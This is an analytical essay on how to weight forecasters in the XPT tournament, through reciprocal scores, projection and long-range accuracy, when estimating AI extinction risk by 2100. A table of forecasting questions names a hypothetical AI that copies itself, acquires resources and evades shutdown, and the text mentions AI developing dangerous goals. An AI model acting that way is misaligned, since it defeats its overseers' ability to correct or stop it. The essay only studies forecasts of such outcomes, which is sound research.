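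For very small probabilities, the ranking of forecasters also depends on whether the score measures error in percentage points or in log-odds. Suppose two people try to predict a median of 0.38%, and one says 0.01% while the other says 1%. The first is off by 0.37 percentage points and the second by 0.62, so a score based on squared distance in percentage points would favor the first. But the second is much closer in log-odds, because 1% is too high by a factor of 2.6 while 0.01% is too low by a factor of 38.

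### When a prediction looks like a belief

In 2025, FRI itself reported a prediction about other people's answers as if it were a belief about the world. Its expert panel, LEAP, had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the panel's first report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

The question actually asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in December 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) points out that an expected share of votes is not a probability. Someone who expects 30% of panellists to choose a scenario should answer 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure of that share. FRI corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

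Even a careful respondent's estimate of the share of the panel that will choose a label can differ from their own probability for that outcome. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose that label if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 27%, nearly three times the expert's probability. Another expert who considers rapid progress impossible could also answer 27%, if they expect 27% of the panel to choose the label by mistake.

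FRI used the indirect wording because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but FRI will be able to count the panel's answers and score the predictions. The XPT handled the same difficulty with 2100 better by asking for both a belief and a prediction. An analyst who weights the XPT's forecasts should use the predictions only to calculate scores, and apply the resulting weights to the beliefs.

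### The missing test

Before the XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who were involved in developing reciprocal scoring, called reciprocal scores a silver standard, an imperfect proxy for real accuracy to be treated warily (*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, 2022). They would consider them credible only if the scores helped to reduce noise and bias in forecasts and to predict objective indicators of the truth.

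They also proposed a check they called shadowing, in which each question about an event would be paired with a question about how other forecasters would answer it. When the outcome was known, researchers could see whether people who had predicted the other forecasts well had also predicted the event well.

The 2021 paper found that two groups of people, working under different incentives, were about equally accurate. It didn't show that the same individuals did well on both kinds of score. The proposal therefore overstates the evidence when it cites the paper to support its claim that the two scores are already known to be highly correlated in the short run.

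The XPT could have shown whether the participants who best predicted other people's views were also better at forecasting events, but the Forecasting Research Institute doesn't appear to have published that evidence. Neither its summary of the 38 resolved questions nor its shorter announcement mentions reciprocal scores.

The test would be worth doing even with so few questions. Suppose reciprocal scores had a correlation of 0.6 with true forecasting skill, as strong as the one between proxy scores and accuracy in the Good Judgment Project. If 44% of the variation in the XPT's accuracy scores came from skill, the correlation between reciprocal scores and accuracy scores would be about 0.6 × √0.44 = 0.40. With 150 participants, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation beyond 0.16, so a correlation of 0.40 should be easy to detect.

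## Does weighting by reciprocal scores lower the AI extinction estimate?

Weighting by reciprocal scores lowers the estimate substantially. Hadshar compares each XPT group's median with that of its top quintile by reciprocal score, the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts. For AI extinction by 2100, the median falls from 0.38% to 0.088% among superforecasters, a factor of about 4, and from 3% to 0.24% among AI experts, a factor of about 12. Whether the lower estimates are better depends on why the participants who were good at predicting others' forecasts were less worried.

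### The top quintile's forecasts

The top quintile consists of 16 superforecasters and five AI experts. The last two columns of the table show the AI experts' median divided by the superforecasters' median.

| Outcome | All superforecasters | Top superforecasters | All AI experts | Top AI experts | Ratio, everyone | Ratio, top quintile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.35% | 0.03% | 35 | 30 |
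| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 0.46% | 5% | 0.5% | 6.8 | 1.1 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.0003% | 200 | 3 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.002% | 1.1% | 0.08% | 37 | 40 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% | 7.9 | 2.7 |

For extinction by 2100, the top AI experts' median is less than three times the top superforecasters', compared with about eight times for the full groups. But for extinction by 2050, the ratio hardly changes, because both medians fall by a factor of about 14 or 15.

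Every top-quintile median is closer to the median of all superforecasters than to that of all AI experts. Most are also lower than both, but Hadshar lists exceptions. The top superforecasters had the same median as all superforecasters for extinction by 2030, one in a million. The top AI experts had higher medians than all superforecasters for catastrophe by 2100 and for extinction by 2030 and 2050. Their median was also higher for catastrophe by 2030 (0.03% against 0.01%), which Hadshar's list omits. In no case did the top scorers have a higher median than their own group.

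The top superforecasters differed from the others mainly on whether an AI catastrophe would kill nearly everyone. Their median for a catastrophe by 2100, meaning a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, is only 15% lower than the median for all superforecasters, while their median for extinction is 77% lower. Dividing the extinction median by the catastrophe median gives about 5% for the top superforecasters and 18% for all of them. The teams' written summaries include the argument that millions of people live in very remote places, and an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Someone who found this convincing could give a very low figure for extinction and an ordinary one for catastrophe. Reweighting therefore changes the superforecasters' catastrophe estimate much less than their extinction estimate.

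### Limits on the pooled estimate

When two groups merge, the new median must lie between the two old ones. At most half of the superforecasters are below their median of 0.38%. At most half of the AI experts are below their median of 3%, so at most half are below 0.38% too. At most half of the merged group is therefore below 0.38%, and by the same reasoning, at most half is above 3%.

The median of all 117 people is therefore between 0.38% and 3%, and that of the 21 top scorers is between 0.088% and 0.24%. These ranges don't overlap, so keeping only the top scorers must lower the pooled median, by a factor of between 1.6 and 34. Superforecasters make up about three-quarters of both pools, so a different mix of the two groups can't explain the drop. An analyst who instead weighted the groups equally and averaged their medians would get a drop from 1.7% to 0.16%.

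Less extreme weights would have a smaller effect. Suppose an analyst keeps every forecaster but doubles a person's weight for each additional standard deviation of reciprocal score. If scores are normally distributed and forecasts fall steadily as scores rise, the medians would shift by about half as many orders of magnitude as when only the top quintile counts. The superforecasters' median would then fall to about 0.18% and the AI experts' to about 0.9%, with the merged median between them.

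### How much five people can show

The top AI experts' 0.24% is the median of only five forecasts, so it is one person's answer. If the five are a random sample from a larger population of similar experts, the range from their lowest forecast to their highest has about a 94% chance of containing that population's median. The range misses it only if all five forecasts fall on the same side, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or one in 16.

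That range is probably very wide. If the five forecasts are as spread out as those of all XPT participants, with a standard deviation of 1.7 orders of magnitude, the range would typically run from about 0.003% to 19%, which includes the full group's 3%. With half that spread, it would run from about 0.025% to 2.3%.

Changing one member of the top quintile could also have raised the median. If one of the three least worried people had narrowly missed the quintile and a very worried expert had made it instead, the median would have been what is now the fourth-lowest forecast. With the wider spread, that forecast is typically about seven times as high as the current median, or roughly 1.7%.

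The superforecasters' figure is firmer but still imprecise. With 16 people, the range from the fifth-lowest to the fifth-highest forecast covers the true median about 92% of the time. Assuming the same spread, that range would run from 0.01% to 0.8%, a factor of about nine on either side of the median.

Medians in the XPT can also move when people drop out for other reasons. FRI surveyed the participants after the tournament, and Hadshar reports that those who replied had XPT medians for AI extinction by 2100 of 0.225% (78 superforecasters) and 2% (21 AI experts). Losing ten superforecasters lowered their median by a factor of 1.7.

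The top quintile's falls are larger than that, but choosing people at random could have produced either one. If the AI experts' forecasts have the assumed spread, about a quarter are below 0.24%. The median of five randomly chosen experts would be that low if at least three came from this quarter, which happens about one time in ten. The median of 16 randomly chosen superforecasters would be 0.088% or less about as often, and both falls would happen together about one time in a hundred.

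Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Hadshar also reports that forecasters with higher reciprocal scores tended to give lower risk estimates within both groups, a result that doesn't depend only on the top quintile. The direction of the shift seems fairly secure, but its size is uncertain, especially for the AI experts.

### Good judges, or people who know the crowd?

The simplest explanation is that people who predict others' forecasts well have better judgement generally. Hadshar calls a link between reciprocal scores and overall accuracy plausible, and says it would justify giving more weight to the lower forecasts, but warns that there isn't enough evidence to establish it for long-range questions.

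Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts, but their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small group that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may simply have known what their colleagues thought.

Ranking all the participants in a single list would therefore give superforecasters extra weight partly because they knew one another. This would pull the pooled estimate towards their 0.38% even if scores were unrelated to forecasts within each group. Ranking people within their own group avoids that problem. Acquaintance could still affect the rankings among superforecasters, but it would explain the low forecasts there only if the best-connected members were also less worried.

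Knowing a group's reputation could also help participants predict its forecasts. In their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues call it critical that forecasters can't know in advance which way the other group leans. But XPT participants had months to learn that superforecasters tended to be sceptical about AI risk and that many experts were worried.

### How projection can produce the same result

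People may also project their own views onto others. Suppose ten forecasters don't know what the others think, and each assumes that everyone else agrees with them. Eight put the risk at 0.1% and two put it at 10%. The median is 0.1%, so the eight predict it exactly and the two are wrong by 9.9 percentage points. The low forecasters score best, although nobody is better than anyone else at judging risk or understanding people. If eight had said 10% and two had said 0.1%, the high forecasters would have scored best.

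This model can't explain the superforecasters' result, because it gives the best scores to people at their group's median, and the top superforecasters were well below theirs. It fits even worse when the score also includes predictions of the experts. If people predict their own view for both groups and the score measures errors in log-odds, the view that scores best is halfway between the two medians, at about 1.1%. Projection would then put the top AI experts' median below 3% and the top superforecasters' above 0.38%.

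The model fits better if we assume that people start from a shared guess about the group and move halfway from it towards their own view. In the table, seven invented superforecasters have a median forecast of 0.4%, but all start by guessing that the median is 1.6%. Each one's final prediction of the median is the geometric mean of 1.6% and their own forecast, which is the halfway point on a logarithmic scale.

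| Own forecast | Prediction of the median | Prediction divided by true median | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006% | 0.1% | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| 0.025% | 0.2% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4% | 0.8% | 2 | 0.4 |
| 1.6% | 1.6% | 4 | 1.2 |
| 6.4% | 3.2% | 8 | 2.8 |
| 25.6% | 6.4% | 16 | 6.0 |

The best prediction comes from the person whose own forecast is 0.1%, a quarter of the group's median. The XPT's top superforecasters were below their group's median by almost the same factor. If the score measures errors in percentage points, the three lowest forecasters rank in the top three. They do well because their low forecasts offset a shared guess that was too high, not because they have any special skill.

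The model's starting guess and amount of projection are invented, so it shows only that projection could produce the superforecasters' result. But a starting guess of 1.6% is plausible, because it lies between the medians of the XPT's two groups and is close to the public's median of 2%.

The XPT provides some direct evidence of projection. In the 2025 journal paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. The model predicts this too, since the person at 6.4% expects a median eight times as high as the true one. But people could also make this mistake because they had failed to understand the sceptics' arguments, which would be a reason to trust their own forecasts less. The finding helps explain why worried participants had lower scores, but it doesn't show whether they were worse judges of the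 risk.

Some projection is also sensible, because someone who has read the same arguments as everyone else can treat their own reaction as evidence of how others reacted. The 2021 model by Karger and colleagues relies on the same reasoning. Projection raises the reciprocal scores of people with common views and lowers those of people with unusual views.

### Does it help that the pattern appears everywhere?

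Within both groups, forecasters with higher reciprocal scores tended to give lower forecasts, and the Forecasting Research Institute found this pattern for every source of catastrophic and extinction risk. A defender of the scores could argue that such a consistent pattern more likely reflects good judgement than a peculiarity of the AI question.

Friendships among superforecasters can't be the only cause, because the top AI experts were also less worried than their colleagues. But projection would also produce that result. A sceptical expert who assumes that others are sceptical will predict superforecasters' answers well, while a very worried expert who projects will guess far too high for superforecasters and may guess too high even for experts. The superforecasters' result is harder to explain by projection, because that requires an extra assumption, such as a starting guess that was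 too high.

Consistency across risks adds little evidence, because participants who gave higher estimates for one risk tended to give higher estimates for the others. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger suggested that this might reflect a general view of how fragile or resilient the world is. A person with such a view would apply it to every question.

The typical forecast was also very low for most other risks. Hadshar gives superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 of 0.074% from nuclear weapons, 0.01% from engineered pathogens and 0.0043% from causes that don't involve humans. Someone who gives tiny probabilities to every disaster, whether from careful thought or a general dislike of dramatic claims, will often be close to these medians.

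The smaller gap between the two groups' top scorers also isn't independent support for the lower estimate. Both groups had to predict the same two sets of opinions. If people project their own views onto others, selecting the best predictors from each group selects people with similar views.

The early accuracy scores provide a rough check on whether skill explains the pattern. Top scorers averaged 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the superforecasters' fall of 0.64 orders of magnitude implies a correlation of about −0.64/(1.4 × 1.7) = −0.27 between reciprocal scores and forecasts. If general forecasting skill is the only reason for that correlation, people with better accuracy scores should also have given lower forecasts.

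The expected strength of that second link depends on how well each score measures skill. Suppose, as in earlier illustrations, that reciprocal scores have a correlation of 0.6 with skill and that 44% of the variation in accuracy scores comes from skill. Skill would then need a correlation of −0.27/0.6 = −0.45 with forecasts, and the correlation between accuracy scores and forecasts would be −0.45 × √0.44 = −0.30. Even if reciprocal scores measured skill perfectly, accuracy scores would have a correlation of −0.18 with forecasts. But the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy and views on long-term risk. With about 150 participants, a true correlation of −0.30 would rarely appear close to zero by chance, though one of −0.18 could more easily do so.

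This is evidence that general forecasting skill isn't the full explanation. Reciprocal scores might still reflect a separate skill at weighing arguments about the distant future, which early questions don't test. But studies linking similar scores to accuracy on short-range questions don't support that possibility, because they measured general forecasting skill.

### Scoring predictions of the other side

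FRI could help distinguish the two explanations by ranking participants only on how well they predicted the opposite group's forecasts. If people project their own views onto others, the superforecasters who best predicted the AI experts' 3% should be more worried than other superforecasters, because their own views are closer to 3%. If good predictors are less worried because they have better judgement, those superforecasters should still give estimates below their group's median.

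The same test is less useful for the AI experts. The experts who best predicted the superforecasters' 0.38% should be less worried than their colleagues under either explanation, so a low median among them wouldn't show which explanation is right.

A starting guess that was too high could obscure the result for superforecasters, but only if it was extreme. If they moved halfway from a shared guess towards their own view, the best predictors of the experts would have forecasts below 0.38% only if that guess was above about 24%. FRI could check this by looking at what superforecasters typically predicted for the experts. It could also check what participants typically predicted for the superforecasters. If that prediction was not above 0.38%, the invented example with the 1.6% guess doesn't describe what happened.

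Predicting the other side's forecasts may also be a better measure of understanding than predicting one's own side's. Karger and colleagues describe related 2021 work by Scoblic and others, who identified four schools of thought about China and argued that the best forecasters would be those who could predict each school's forecasts. To predict the other side well, forecasters must turn arguments they may reject into numbers, and knowing their own colleagues helps less. They can still succeed by remembering a group's reputation.

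Another approach is to compare participants whose own forecasts were similar. Two people who both put AI extinction at 0.4% would project the same view onto others, so a difference in their reciprocal scores must come from something else. If the better scorer in such pairs was usually also more accurate on the resolved questions, reciprocal scores would contain information about skill.

This comparison could support the scores without supporting a lower estimate. If an analyst removed the part of each score that the person's own forecast could explain, the resulting weights would be unrelated to the forecasts and couldn't systematically move the pooled estimate. The correction would remove projection, but also any real tendency for better judges to be less worried. Ranking superforecasters by how well they predicted the experts' forecasts preserves any such tendency, so it is the more useful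 test for deciding between 0.38% and 0.088%.

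## Can accuracy over three years tell us whom to trust about 2100?

Weighting forecasters by short-run accuracy makes sense only if people who forecast better over three years also forecast better over nearly eighty years, and about an event that has never happened. There is little direct evidence that they do. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that most research on human forecasting covers periods of up to two years. In one large competition, the average question was open for 214 days.

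*How feasible is long-range forecasting*, a review from Open Philanthropy, found it hard to learn much about long-range accuracy from old predictions about the distant future. Many were too vague to score, the facts needed to check them were sometimes hard to find, and forecasters rarely said how confident they were.

The answer depends largely on how quickly skill at one horizon stops being relevant to longer ones. Suppose skill at any horizon has a correlation of 0.9 with skill at twice that horizon. Going from three years to 78 takes about 4.7 doublings, so the correlation between skill at those two horizons would be 0.61. If the correlation per doubling is 0.7, it would be only 0.19. If 44% of the variation in accuracy scores comes from skill, as in earlier examples, the XPT's top quintile would be about 0.57 standard deviations better than average at forecasting 2100 in the first case,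 and 0.17 in the second. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, or whether the correlation falls by the same factor with each doubling.

### What could carry over, and what might not

Some of what makes people accurate has no obvious connection to how far ahead they are forecasting. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the best forecasters in that tournament scored higher on intelligence and political knowledge and were more open-minded. They also spent more time deliberating and updating their forecasts, and benefited from training in probability and working in teams. Someone who puts in this effort and checks how often similar things have happened before should avoid some mistakes over any time horizon.

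A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argues that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, so one that fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records probably isn't good enough to be an exception. This is a reasonable starting point, but it assumes that those people's records are relevant to the argument in question.

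Individual XPT participants failed to beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, so expecting little change was a good strategy for questions about the first three years. The same strategy would produce bad forecasts for 2100 if AI eventually transformed the world.

Forecasters also need some theory of how advanced AI would behave. Rosenberg and colleagues found that worried and sceptical participants disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. A forecaster's accuracy on elections or hydrogen prices is weak evidence about which starting point is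 better.

Forecasting very small probabilities is a separate problem. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers write in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments that established superforecasters' skill used questions to which the question writers thought the chance of a yes was between 10% and 90%. They expect the benefit of superforecasting methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and say that nobody has tested how rare events must be before the benefit disappears.

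Testing which forecasters are more accurate about unlikely events would take many questions. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a set of unrelated events a 0.38% chance and another gives each 3%, the same as the XPT groups' medians for AI extinction. If none of the events happens, there would have to be about 112 of them for the evidence to favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1. The XPT has 38 resolved questions of all kinds.

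### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

The closest thing to a long-range test comes from forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), once the 25-year outcomes of the 1997 forecasts were known. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with a test explosion as proof, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders, including successful secessions.

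The table compares specialists in each topic with the other forecasters, who were well-educated generalists. It gives average Brier errors, where lower is better. The base-rate rule gives every country the same probability, equal to how often the event happened, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Topic and period | Specialists | Generalists | Base-rate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
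| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The specialists were clearly better than the generalists on nuclear weapons. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to events that happened and 9% to events that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the generalists. The specialists had no advantage on borders at any time horizon.

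Errors grew with time on both topics, about 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear questions. Part of this growth would occur even if skill stayed constant, because more events happen in 25 years than in five, and the base-rate rule's errors grew too. But the forecasters' lead over the rule also shrank. The nuclear specialists' errors were about two-thirds lower than the rule's at 10 years and half lower at 25. On borders, both groups' errors were about a third lower at 10 years and an eighth lower at 25.

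These results give some support to the idea that early skill carries over to later forecasts. Specialists stayed ahead on the topic where they led early and never gained a lead on the other. If the XPT follows the same pattern, we should expect little later difference between superforecasters and experts, who nearly tied on its early questions. But two topics are weak evidence for a general rule, and the study compared groups, so it doesn't show that the individuals who were most accurate over five years were also most accurate over 25.

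The 25-year result for nuclear weapons also tests long-range forecasting less than it appears to. Only India and Pakistan, in 1998, and North Korea, in 2006, became declared nuclear powers. Across both sets of forecasts, five of the 42 questions about nuclear weapons had a yes within 25 years, and four of those five had a yes within ten. The fifth was the 1988 question about North Korea. The specialists therefore succeeded over 25 years mostly by predicting events that happened within a decade and correctly expecting no change elsewhere.

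Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the study. They chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, the samples were small, and participants had roughly a minute per country. Participants also had to answer in multiples of 10%, with instructions to round anything below 5% down to zero. On that scale, the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% would both have been zero.

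### Experts and generalists on nuclear war

The 1997 participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. This is closer to the XPT's main question, because it concerns a catastrophe that would be hard to forecast from past frequencies. The average answers were:

| Period from 1997 | Proliferation specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
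| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

There was no nuclear attack in the first 25 years, so the specialists have better scores so far. But their forecasts for 50 and 100 years are almost the same as the generalists', so giving the specialists extra weight would hardly change the average. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that knowing who was more skilled can't reduce uncertainty about whether there will be a nuclear war by 2047 or 2097.

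The XPT has the opposite pattern, with much more disagreement about the distant future than about the near future.

The specialists' better record on nuclear war also depends on a single outcome. If each group's average is treated as one forecast, 25 years without a nuclear war favour the specialists by only 1.09 to 1. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists' average Brier error would have been 0.85, worse than the generalists' 0.73. The researchers recommend logarithmic scoring for catastrophes because it penalises a forecaster much more heavily for giving a tiny probability to something that happens.

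### When both sides expect the same thing

The XPT's most and least worried participants largely agreed on its 45 shorter-run indicators, so the outcomes could hardly show which side forecast better. Even where the groups differed, the difference could be modest compared with the error. AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, whereas the median superforecaster had expected this in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, according to Rosenberg and colleagues.

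If two people give an event the same probability, learning whether it happens will not, on average, narrow the gap in percentage points between their estimates of extinction risk, even if both would change their minds a lot. This follows from the basic rule of probability that a person's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is.

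A question about an earlier event can be expected to narrow the gap between two forecasters' extinction estimates only if they disagree about its answer. Suppose a worried forecaster puts extinction at 20%, a sceptic puts it at 0.1%, and both give the earlier event a 30% chance. If the event happened, the worried forecaster would move to 34% and the sceptic to 0.2%, a gap of 33.8 points. If it didn't, they would move to 14% and about 0.06%, a gap of about 13.9 points. Weighted by 30% and 70%, these gaps average 19.9 points, the same as the gap they have now.

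### The search for a decisive question

FRI also searched for such questions in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics, and nine of those were superforecasters. Participants forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, which FRI defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Their estimates hardly converged, with the sceptics' median ending at 0.12% and the worried group's at 20%.

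FRI and the participants came up with about 250 ideas for questions that would resolve by 2030. They then estimated how likely the most promising events were and how much each would change their view of the risk. The table gives median answers for five of these events. The last two columns show what the group's estimate of existential catastrophe would be if the event happened and if it didn't.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, worried group | Chance, sceptics | Risk estimate, worried group (yes / no) | Risk estimate, sceptics (yes / no) |
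|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend | 5% | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
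| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

These are medians for each column, so the numbers in a row need not fit together as one person's would.

The first question was among those whose answers would most narrow the disagreement between the two sides. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning its answer would reduce the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points on average, or by about 5%. The worried group thought a yes was 25 times as likely as the sceptics did, so a yes would be strong evidence about which group understood AI development better. Yet the sceptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe would still be only 1%.

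The question about mandatory testing shows even more clearly that forecasting skill and views on risk can be unrelated. A yes would favour the worried group by 8 to 1 and a no would favour the sceptics by 4.5 to 1, so the answer will considerably affect the two groups' accuracy scores. But the median participant in each group didn't think it had any bearing on existential catastrophe. Anyone who uses the result to reweight the forecasters' risk estimates has to believe that being right about regulation makes a person more trustworthy about extinction.

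Todd reports that AI has since solved a Millennium Prize Problem. If that meets the mathematics question's criteria, the result favours the sceptics by 2 to 1, but few people would take this as a reason to prefer an estimate of 0.12% to one of 20%.

The gap closes so little partly because the sceptics' estimates were so low. A person who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because that possibility alone would raise their present estimate above 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues also suggest that better questions may exist, or that events before 2030 come too early to reveal much about 2100.

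The two groups' longer-term expectations support that last explanation. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental tasks by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups were much closer on whether AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes within a thousand years, with medians of 40% and 30%. A forecaster's record up to 2025 is weak evidence about which group has the timing right.

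### How to find more informative questions

FRI has also tried a more systematic way to find useful questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three highly skilled generalist forecasters. Each person named events that were reasonably likely and would significantly change their estimate of AI extinction by 2100. They could then name further events that would matter if the first one happened, producing a branching tree.

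The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with clear criteria. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view of extinction. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which is higher when an event is likely enough to matter and would change the forecaster's view a lot. A question would have the maximum value if its answer showed for certain whether AI would cause extinction.

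The team compared some of their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving in 2030, the team's were on average nine times as informative. Their best question overall, with 6.34% of the maximum value, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. Their best for 2030, with 3.55%, was whether AI systems would seriously restrict people's rights or access to basic services, for example by keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The best platform question had 0.28%.

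So some questions can be much better than the usual ones about benchmarks, but even their answers would leave most of the uncertainty unresolved. The ratings also come from only eight people, all relatively sceptical about AI risk. Value of information measures how much forecasters expect an event to change their minds, so a high score doesn't show that people who forecast the question correctly are more reliable about extinction.

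### What the 2030 questions can add

Many of the XPT's remaining short- and medium-run questions resolve in 2030. One is the question about Nick Bostrom and AGI, where experts gave "yes" nine times the probability that superforecasters did. Others ask about the date of the first publicly known advanced AI system, US spending on computer research, the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and software's share of the US economy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the answers will show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risk.

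They will also let FRI test directly whether skill lasts, by comparing the same people's scores over three years and over eight. If the correlation between skill at one horizon and skill at twice that horizon is 0.9, the true correlation between three-year and eight-year skill should be about 0.86. If it is 0.7, the true correlation should be about 0.60. If skill accounts for 44% of the variation in each set of scores, the observed correlations would be about 0.38 and 0.27. With 150 participants, the margin of error is roughly 0.15, so FRI would struggle to tell whether skill fades slowly or quickly. A correlation near zero would be easier to interpret, and would seriously weaken the case for using early accuracy as a guide to 2100.

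The same data can't test the extinction forecasts themselves. The superforecasters' median probability of AI extinction by 2030 is 1/3,800 of their median for 2100, and the AI experts' is 1/150 of theirs. If humanity survives to the end of 2030, that will favour the superforecasters' forecast over the experts' by a likelihood ratio of 1.0002 to 1. Survival to 2050 would raise the ratio to only 1.01 to 1.

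A yes on the Bostrom question also wouldn't show whether people could control AGI. When Forecasting Research Institute staff published the adversarial collaboration, they left open whether, and how much, a group that turned out to be right about AI in 2030 should be trusted about 2100.

### AI forecasters raise the same question

Alexander writes that AI systems now rival the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, so researchers need to learn how this success declines on other kinds of question.

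An AI system can answer thousands of questions, which would largely remove luck from its accuracy score. If performance on any two questions correlates at 0.02, as in an earlier example, raising the number of questions from 38 to 1,000 increases the score's reliability from 0.44 to 0.95. But if the questions cover only the next few months, even a very reliable score measures only how well the system forecasts that period.

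FRI has already found evidence that AI forecasters' skill doesn't fully carry over to other kinds of questions. About a year before Alexander's article, it tested AI systems on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. FRI is working on a new benchmark to measure the difference.

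Progress here would help researchers find decisive questions. Rosenberg and colleagues asked people to consider only one event at a time, so they couldn't tell how participants would react to several surprises together. Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 possible combinations, which is far too many for a human panel to consider, but an AI system could manage them.

FRI is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to check forecasts about cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, or replay it many times to find out how likely each outcome was. Tetlock and colleagues had recommended simulations for much the same reason. The real world runs only once, so nobody can know whether the risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was large or negligible.

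Researchers could use the same games to test whether the forecasters who are most accurate ten turns ahead are also the most accurate two hundred turns ahead. That would be a far larger test of lasting skill than the 1988 and 1997 forecasts allow. But the games have fixed rules, while forecasts of AI extinction depend on how a technology that doesn't yet exist will behave.
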